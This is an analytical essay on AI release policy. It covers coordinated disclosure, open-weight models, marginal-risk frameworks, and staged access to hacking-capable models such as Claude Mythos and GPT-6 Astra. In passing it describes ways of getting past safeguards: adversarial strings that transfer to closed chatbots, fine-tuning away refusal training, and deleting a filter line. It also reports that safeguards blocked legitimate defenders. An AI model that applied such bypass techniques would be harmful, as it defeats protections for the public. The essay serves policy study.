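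Adam Clore, who co-wrote the study, told *MIT Technology Review* that the patch was incomplete and that the technology would keep changing. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, thought the test had been too easy and wanted safeguards built into the AI tools. If they are right, defenders will have to repeat the work as the tools improve. The patch also has no effect at DNA companies that don't screen their orders. These limits are reasons to expect more rounds of disclosure, but they don't make the first one a mistake.

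### How often there is someone to warn

Coordinated disclosure probably suits only a small minority of AI research, because few papers describe a flaw that identifiable defenders could patch. Only 15 percent of the NeurIPS papers in 2020 were mainly about applications, and more than half were about algorithms, theory or general methods such as deep learning. A researcher who develops a faster training method, for example, has nobody in particular to warn and no flaw for them to fix. The share of papers about applications is only a rough guide to how many describe a patchable flaw, since a general method can expose a specific weakness and most applied papers expose none.

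Sometimes there are defenders but no quick patch, as with companies exposed to faked voices or readers of machine-written propaganda.

The conditions are most often met when research reveals a weakness in a particular system. NeurIPS already tells researchers who report such weaknesses to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. If a researcher finds a request that makes a hosted chatbot ignore its safety rules, the company that runs it can fix the problem for all its users. If the same request works on a model that people have downloaded, no fix will reach every copy.

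## Open-weight models and the added risk they bring

GPT-2 was so weak that the people who downloaded it did little visible harm. Since 2023, companies have released the weights of much stronger models, and the debate over openness has mostly been about them.

### From LLaMA to GLM 5.3

In early 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models. It published the code but gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later somebody leaked the weights, and anyone could download them. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, expected such leaks to be frequent, because a model's weights usually take up less than 256 gigabytes and people can share a file of that size without leaving a trace.

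Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to the public in July 2023. It called the model open source, but the license barred companies with over 700 million monthly users from using it commercially and barred everyone from training other language models on its output. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, called Meta's label false and misleading. Because criminals can ignore license terms, Seger and colleagues set licensing aside and ask only whether the public can get the weights.

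In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivaled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM models soon followed. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, but Chinese companies kept their lead. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that most of the capable open-weight models in September 2026 were Chinese, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3.

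### The case for open weights

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that the benefits and dangers of open weights come from the same few properties. Many people can get the model, alter it and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot take it back or monitor how they use it. Most of the paper's 25 authors worked at universities and non-profits, and one worked at Meta.

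A hospital can run an open-weight model on patients' records without sending them to another company. Scientists can repeat an experiment years later on the same model and run studies that a company's filters would block, such as simulations of human behavior that include abusive speech. Small companies can build products on a model they couldn't afford to train. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Llama 2 would have cost about $6 million.

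They also argue that closed models "implicitly impose a monolithic view" of acceptable behavior, because one company sets the rules for everybody. People who have the weights can change those rules. If many products depend on a single model, one flaw affects them all, as Meltdown and Spectre affected products that used Intel and ARM processors.

Kapoor and colleagues qualify most of these claims. Weights don't reveal the training data. Developers of open models see fewer of their users' requests, so they have less to learn from. And open weights do little to reduce the market power of the handful of companies that dominate AI chips.

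In 2023, Seger and colleagues called Meta a particularly vocal supporter of openness, and Meta still campaigns for it. Lawfare reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 230 others signed a letter warning the American government against broad restrictions on open models. In the letter, which Microsoft (2026) published in August, the signatories say open weights "make advanced AI more accessible, adaptable, and widely available".

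Meta has become more selective about which of its own models it opens, however. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is available only through an interface. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay about countries that build their own models, quotes an assessment that a model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing" and raises the possibility that Meta will keep its best future models closed. Meta used to release the weights of its main language model, but in August it released those of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that can run on a personal device. Meta's reasons for the change could be safety, profit or both.

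Some Americans now also defend open weights as a way to compete with China. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that developers who want a model they can modify increasingly start with Qwen or DeepSeek, partly because American companies release open models irregularly. It also reports that independent testers found the Chinese models far easier to trick into ignoring their safety rules. The institute proposes letting American laboratories cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they release capable open models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. Better American models would make honest users' products safer, but criminals could still use whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

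### The case for restraint

Seger and many of her co-authors worked at GovAI, which had left Oxford two years earlier. They apply the factors from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's 2020 paper directly to open models, and they thank Shevlane for his comments.

They agree that openness has done more good than harm for most software and for AI up to that point. But they claim that some models in the near future will be too dangerous to release openly, "at least initially", because they could help people make biological weapons or attack power grids. They concede that the models of 2023 had probably not reached that level. As part of their evidence about future models, they cite a warning from the AI company Anthropic, which expected serious biological risks within two to three years.

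The main argument that open-weight models add risk is that a developer can no longer enforce its safeguards once it publishes the weights. For example, users could switch off the safety filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. They could also fine-tune a model on harmful examples that a company might have spotted if users had to go through its interface. Published weights can also help people attack other models. Researchers used two open models to find strings of characters that made a chatbot obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private.

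Open weights also remove the largest expense, which is training the model. Seger and colleagues estimate that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2 model, whereas anyone could rent machines to run it for about $4 an hour. A large spam campaign would need a lot of machine time, but someone looking for a single weakness in a water company's software might need very little.

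Users may also choose not to install safety updates. People usually install patches for ordinary software because the patches protect them, but a safety update to an AI model often restricts what the model can do. Users who want an image generator to make nude art, for instance, have a reason to keep the old version.

For these reasons, Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that publishing AI models helps attackers more, relative to defenders, than publishing ordinary software does. They suggest getting some of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as staged release, structured access, rewards for people who report safety problems, and audits by experts whom the developer doesn't choose. Governments could enforce safety measures through licensing or liability law if companies don't adopt them voluntarily.

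This case is strongest for harms that need only a few uses of a very capable model. It is weaker for common crimes, because Seger and colleagues don't measure how much an open model adds to what criminals can already do.

### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues focus on marginal risk, which is the risk that an open model adds to the risk from existing tools or closed models. Suppose 100 criminals try the same fraud. Twenty succeed with existing tools, 22 with a closed chatbot, and 23 with an open model. The open model's marginal risk is three successes compared with existing tools, but only one compared with the closed chatbot. Attributing all 23 successes to the open model's release would greatly exaggerate its effect.

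Kapoor and colleagues divide the analysis into six steps and try it on two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat and the attackers | Hackers, working alone or for a state, search for flaws automatically | Individuals and online groups target people they know or public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have good tools, some of them free | People already used Photoshop, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
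| 3. Describe the defenses without open models | Defenders run the same tools, layer their protections and pay for reports of flaws | Websites remove images that victims report |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | People fine-tune open models to depict a particular person, and novices can then use them |
| 5. Ask how easily defenses can adapt | Fairly easily, since defenders can use AI too | With difficulty, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
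| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders will keep better tools, and stronger models won't shift the balance much | People will go on misusing the models that are already public |

Kapoor and colleagues judge the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for non-consensual intimate images. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six-step framework for assessing risk and found six incomplete. One of these, Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, gave no evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study may still be right.

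### How this differs from the 2020 framework

The two approaches have a lot in common. Shevlane and Dafoe's counterfactual possession, which concerns what attackers would know anyway, resembles the second step, and their questions about whether a solution exists and can spread resemble the fifth. Both groups want people to specify which attackers they mean. Neither approach weighs the general benefits of openness against the harm. Kapoor and colleagues cite the 2020 paper only for the point that the balance between attackers and defenders can be unstable. They built their steps on threat modeling, a method from computer security, so most of the similarity probably arose independently.

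Kapoor and colleagues compare a release with the world as it is, including every model that is already public. Shevlane and Dafoe instead told researchers to ignore what their colleagues would publish and to choose the policy they would want for the whole field. Kapoor and colleagues also analyze one kind of misuse at a time and ask for evidence, while Shevlane and Dafoe let researchers reason about a whole line of work before any harm appears.

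The marginal-risk comparison is more realistic for one company making one decision, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally good one is already easy to download. But if every company makes the comparison in turn, each can say it added little risk while the total grows, which is the problem Shevlane and Dafoe wanted their rule to prevent. Evaluators could detect this growth by also comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date, such as the start of 2023.

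### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI used a marginal-risk comparison when it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that somebody would retrain the model for harm, so they retrained it that way first. They call this malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, exercises that involve breaking into a system to find hidden text.

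Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a better test than asking a model dangerous questions and counting its refusals, since an attacker would remove the refusals. It resembles Seger and colleagues' advice to consider, before releasing a model, how people might fine-tune it, though OpenAI may not have taken the idea from them. The test's weaknesses are that OpenAI examined its own product and that an attacker with more time or better data might get further.

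The comparison with other open models also depended on what rivals had already released. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8 and a Qwen model released 11 days earlier scores 145.8, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that it wasn't pushing the open frontier forward. Companies that do push it forward couldn't say the same, and nothing obliges them to make the comparison.

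### How far open models trail closed ones

A developer who keeps the most capable models closed gives everyone else some time before similar abilities become freely available. Researchers estimate this delay by pairing an open model with the closed model it matches in ability and counting the months between their releases.

| Who measured | Ability | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | To October 2025 | 3 months |
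| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The 2026 figure from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI systems, comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as closed models released four months earlier. The second was a set of simulated company networks that a model had to break into by itself. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older.

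AISI also found that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was weaker, but an attacker could make 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and its staff did little to get the best out of the open models, so real abilities may differ in either direction. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so Epoch AI's October figure doesn't show that open models have fallen further behind since the summer. Both GLM-5.2 comparisons were with closed models released before April 2026, when two new closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.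 The Decoder reports that the two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models works like an unplanned staged release. Defenders with access to the closed models have perhaps half a year to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download similarly capable ones. That is long enough to patch a popular browser, but it may not be long enough for a hospital to secure old equipment.

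Attackers can also work out software flaws by reading the fixes for them. Software makers that work in public often publish a fix in their code before users receive the update, which gives attackers time to exploit the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed in 2024 that stronger models wouldn't change the balance between attack and defense much. Epoch AI's result is a good reason to redo their analysis of software flaws, though it doesn't show that attackers have used this method. Browser makers can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

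Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

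### How long safeguards last

A developer that publishes a model's weights must rely mostly on training the model to refuse harmful requests, and AISI says people with the weights can often easily reverse this training. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers asked again a few times. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting.

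Safeguards on closed models also fail. Kapoor and colleagues point out that customers have removed them by fine-tuning the models through the developers' own services, so a fair comparison would use closed models' actual safeguards, not perfect ones. The lasting difference is that the host of a closed model can repair its safeguards after they fail.

### What trials of misuse found

Researchers usually measure how much a model helps an attacker, often called uplift, by giving one group the model and another group only the internet, then comparing their work. Kapoor and colleagues cite two such studies from 2024 on biological attacks. Neither found that language models significantly improved people's access to the necessary information. Information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs laboratory skill.

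These findings are reassuring about the models of early 2024, but they are out of date. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that models now beat its expert baseline by up to 60 percent on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. Models were also getting better at helping people during laboratory work, which had remained an obstacle in the older studies. Still, a model that answers questions better than an expert doesn't necessarily enable a novice to make a pathogen. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss don't settle this either, because they measured what the model could do, not what people achieved with it.

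For fake sexual images, nobody needs a trial, because the victims already exist.

### What governments decided

In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote the report, and in 2024 it advised monitoring the risks but not restricting the models for the time being. The agency thought that other countries could use American models to strengthen their militaries and intelligence services, but that sharing the models could also bring the United States closer to its allies.

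The department followed similar reasoning in January 2025, when it wrote export controls for the weights of the most advanced AI models. It exempted any model whose weights the developer had published, because it judged that the benefits of open weights currently outweighed the risks. The Trump administration dropped the whole rule that May.

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open models from some documentation requirements, unless the model poses what the act calls a systemic risk. The act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Epoch AI's estimates for leading open models of 2025 and early 2026, including gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5, run from 4.0 to 5.8 × 10^24, about half of that threshold. Regulators can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, but a rule based on computing power may overlook open models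 that are only a few months behind the best.

In 2026 American officials worried more about where open models came from. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a license to give foreigners access to two new models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody. No government could get GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, switched off for everybody in this way. The Next Web reported in August that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk had so far covered certain closed models but no open ones. An article in Tech Policy Press opposed banning open models but argued that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

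Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions on Chinese AI companies were possible if they had copied American models by training on their answers, a technique called distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that by mid-October the government had not put any of these companies on its trade blacklist over distillation. In November, a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, said officials were considering the milder step of requiring companies such as Airbnb to publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. Disclosure might embarrass a business into switching, but it would not stop criminals from using the models.

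Export controls may also shrink the supply of Chinese models. According to CNAS, a Washington think tank, Beijing announced draft controls in October 2026 that could signal a move away from its long support for open weights. Such controls could stop future releases, but people would keep the models they had already downloaded.

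## Limited release of models with strong hacking skills

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI staged access by user for far stronger models that could find and exploit software flaws. They first let chosen defenders use these models, and later gave everyone else versions that blocked most of that work. Both companies kept the weights private, so they could at any time change who had access and what each user could do.

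### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not plan to release the model publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a program to let selected organizations search important software for flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic named 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

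Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) they sent and $125 per million the model produced. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days. One early find was a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The maintainers had fixed it before the announcement.

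The partners' contracts included confidentiality terms that limited how widely they could share their findings. Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, reports that Anthropic loosened these terms in May. Partners could then share findings and tools with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers or the public, as long as they followed the usual rules of disclosure. Anthropic said the partners had asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared that attackers would target them.

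On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new group included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, which the first group had mostly lacked. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. Anthropic declined to name the new organizations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

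### One model under two names

Anthropic had said that wider access would depend on better safeguards. A week after the expansion, it released a model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers as Claude Mythos 5.

If a Fable user's request looks to Anthropic's software like risky work in hacking or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. VKTR reports that this happens in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. Unlike people who had only the smaller versions of GPT-2, Fable users get the full model for most work. They lose only the abilities that Anthropic thinks are dangerous and the full model's answers to some harmless requests flagged by mistake. This is close to the structured access that Shevlane proposed in 2022, though neither the Glasswing announcement nor OpenAI's account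 of its own restrictions cites him.

Central control also meant that defenders could all lose access at once. In June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an American export order, so defenders lost access along with everyone else. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the security industry. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations after the government approved.

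In August Anthropic began offering some customers results from Mythos 5 without access to the model itself. A business could have the model scan its code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but couldn't ask it to write an attack. Security companies could build similar tools for their own customers. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that most of the danger comes from letting people steer the model directly. Offering only the results is a sensible way to help a hospital that has no security researchers. It protects less well when the code is open source, because a list of flaws in software that thousands of people run would also help an attacker.

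On 6 October Anthropic opened its most capable models to a wider range of security workers and sorted them into three tiers. The table is based on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as they stood in early December.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, checking reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
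| Red Team | Authorized test attacks and the tools for them | Organizations, for up to 75 people | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorized high-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 people | None, because the US government helps review each case |

An independent researcher can apply for the lowest tier with a paid account and a government identity card. Red Team applicants must show, for example, that their staff have professional certifications, and must attest that they run background checks. Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to look for misuse, and it bans some uses, such as extortion, in every tier. It moved the Glasswing members to the Specialized tier. In six months, access had grown from about 50 organizations to anyone who could prove their identity and describe real security work.

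### OpenAI's Daybreak program and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI started with a wider group of defenders and a weaker model than Anthropic did. A week after the Mythos announcement, it began releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused fewer security requests, to thousands of defenders whose identity it had checked. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* described this as a disagreement in philosophy between the two companies. By October, Anthropic's program had become much like OpenAI's.

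In August OpenAI divided its Daybreak program into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives security teams OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as reviewing code and testing patches. According to UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*, Daybreak Red is for trusted partners who carry out authorized attacks, and it came with a new specialized model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been complaining that the leading models refused legitimate requests.

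GPT-6 Astra was stronger still. On 1 September OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a goal. During one OpenAI test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in a browser component. OpenAI said it was reporting them to the maintainers.

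OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. On OpenAI's test of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would still have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts aren't independent, though, and OpenAI also runs separate programs that look for abuse across conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

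OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. At first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and Daybreak Blue members were to follow. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organizations. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that ordinary users disliked the staggered release, and that Sam Altman apologized and promised broader access soon. OpenAI has apparently added to its specialized models since then, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which presents a later version of Mythos, includes a test score for a model called GPT-6 Cyber.

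### What outsiders found about the models

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on its simulations of multi-step attacks. According to Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulations from start to finish. This is a secondhand account from the model's developer, but it fits the jump in hacking ability that the institute itself saw in two models released in April.

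Epoch AI collected about 15 public tests and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, which are working ways to take advantage of flaws. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and an attacker needs both. A defender can often fix a flaw without exploiting it, although an exploit can show which flaws are urgent.

The evidence suggests that the ability to find vulnerabilities was already common among AI models. In June someone reported that Fable 5 would identify some vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case would write code to demonstrate an attack. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration. Withholding Fable 5 would not have protected anyone from those attacks. Anthropic stood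 to gain a lot from this result because its model was offline at the time, but others can check it.

Under the 2020 framework, attackers' counterfactual possession was high for ordinary flaws, which they would likely have found anyway, and much lower for difficult exploits. Anthropic drew roughly this line for its public models. According to SecurityWeek, Claude Opus 5, released in July, lets anyone search source code for flaws but blocks requests to generate exploits.

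### What defenders did with the head start

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The partners supplied these figures and Anthropic chose to publish them, but outsiders can see Mozilla's fixes fairly easily.

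Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 projects and sent reports privately to their maintainers, following the custom of waiting about 90 days before publishing the details. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the company's early count in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated the count.

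| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a known patch | 6% | 12% |

The share with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day, while maintainers patched about 3. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if no more reports arrived. The real backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic misses some unannounced patches and some reports describe flaws that are minor or not real. However, a flaw counts as patched once its maintainers release a fix, even if users have not installed it.

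Anthropic says high or critical flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but that average can include only flaws already patched. In May, those were 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

People also had to check findings before reporting them. By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed about 94 percent as real. Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws, and it attributes much of the gap to limited capacity. It had also sent 3,225 reports without this check, sometimes because maintainers asked for them.

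Businesses fixed their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, used an ordinary Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws. They could pay their own programmers to make the fixes and needed no one else's agreement.

These results support Shevlane and Dafoe's view that software favors defenders, at least for large companies that own their code. Volunteer projects can also patch their software in principle, but they have too few people to write the patches. More access to the models won't fix this unless the models also do more of the repair work. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches, and in August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source projects.

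These figures measure repairs. Nobody has shown how many attacks the repairs prevented. Showing that would require knowing which flaws attackers would have found on their own.

### Who had to wait

The first Glasswing group was mostly large technology companies. Many of them could have found plenty of flaws without Mythos, so under the framework they had less to gain than a medium-sized company with good programmers and no research team. But how far a fix spreads also matters under the framework, and Anthropic's choice makes sense on those grounds because a single fix by Microsoft can protect an enormous number of customers. A small water company could do little with the model and gains more when its software vendors fix their products.

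The choice is harder to defend for the organizations in between. Hospital suppliers, regional power companies and small security firms have the staff to use such a model, but most had to wait until June or October. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best tools, but it had admitted about 200 organizations. Open-source maintainers could apply from the start, though applying takes time and they are already short of it.

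The safeguards also hinder defenders outside the programs. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged limiting Astra would block some legitimate efforts to fix weaknesses. The company expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and said it would adjust them. Anthropic said much the same about Fable 5.

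### How long the head start lasts

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI released Astra five months after the Mythos announcement, but with safeguards. How soon open-weight models become as capable matters more to defenders, because users can remove those models' safeguards.

Open-weight models had recently trailed closed ones in hacking by about four to seven months. If that lag held, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. The actual date is probably later, because Mythos was an unusually large step and Kimi K3 still trailed the best American models by a wide margin. Even so, a one-year delay would be much shorter than the time open-source maintainers would need at their present pace.

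Restricted abilities also move quickly into a company's cheaper models. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5, part of Anthropic's general line, scored 67.6 percent on a test of simulated attacks, compared with 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1. Safeguards, rather than a lack of skill, now keep Opus 5.5's ordinary users from abilities that Anthropic withheld in the spring. This makes it more important that the safeguards work, and the company can't assume they will be enough when other developers release similar models without any.

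According to CyberScoop, a group of industry bodies, including the Cloud Security Alliance, concluded that organizations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

### The critics and the companies' replies

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the two companies now help decide which security businesses can compete. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and a rival without the model might struggle to match what they build with it. Anthropic and OpenAI also profit. OpenAI regards sales of defensive tools as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune, and both companies were considering going public.

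Anthropic responded by widening access and eventually publishing its criteria, so outsiders can at least read and dispute them. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. But Anthropic still judges the applications, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Shevlane hoped that democratic governments would eventually set such rules. The US government now helps review the highest tier, but this gives foreign defenders little say.

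Critics also doubted claims that they couldn't check. In April Anthropic announced thousands of serious software flaws but gave details of only a few. Soon afterward, the security company VulnCheck searched CVE, the public catalog of software flaws, and found 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers and only one that explicitly credited Glasswing. Anthropic answered that publishing details before a patch reached users would help attackers, which is the usual reasoning behind coordinated disclosure.

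Anthropic also offered a partial way to check its claims. For each flaw, it publishes a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the full description. Nobody can work backward from the code to the flaw. When Anthropic later reveals the description, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A match proves that Anthropic had written the description when it published the hash, but not that the flaw was serious.

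About three weeks after this list went online, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that it had not grown beyond 27 fixed flaws and that ten others had passed the 90-day limit without publication. He also found patches dated before Anthropic's reports, which suggests that other people had sometimes found the same flaws first. That weakens Anthropic's claim to credit but strengthens its case for hurrying, since attackers could find them too. By November outside authorities and maintainers had issued 733 identifiers for the program's findings, so the early complaint that there was little to see no longer holds.

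The severity ratings deserve more doubt. Reviewers checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and found that 91 percent were real but only 62 percent were that serious. Anthropic had hired the firms that did most of this work, so their check is useful but not fully independent. The assessment of Astra has the same problem. The Michael Dukakis Institute praised OpenAI for disclosing a good deal against its own interest, but pointed out that "Critical" is a level on OpenAI's own scale and that OpenAI did the assessment itself.

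People suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity over GPT-2, but that suspicion carries less weight this time because outside testers confirmed a large advance and maintainers have fixed hundreds of real flaws. Simon Willison, a developer with no stake in Glasswing's success, titled his launch-day post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). A company can want publicity and still be right about the danger. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether a company chose the right defenders, because they would need names that both companies have declined to give.

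## Secrecy and pauses at the leading AI companies

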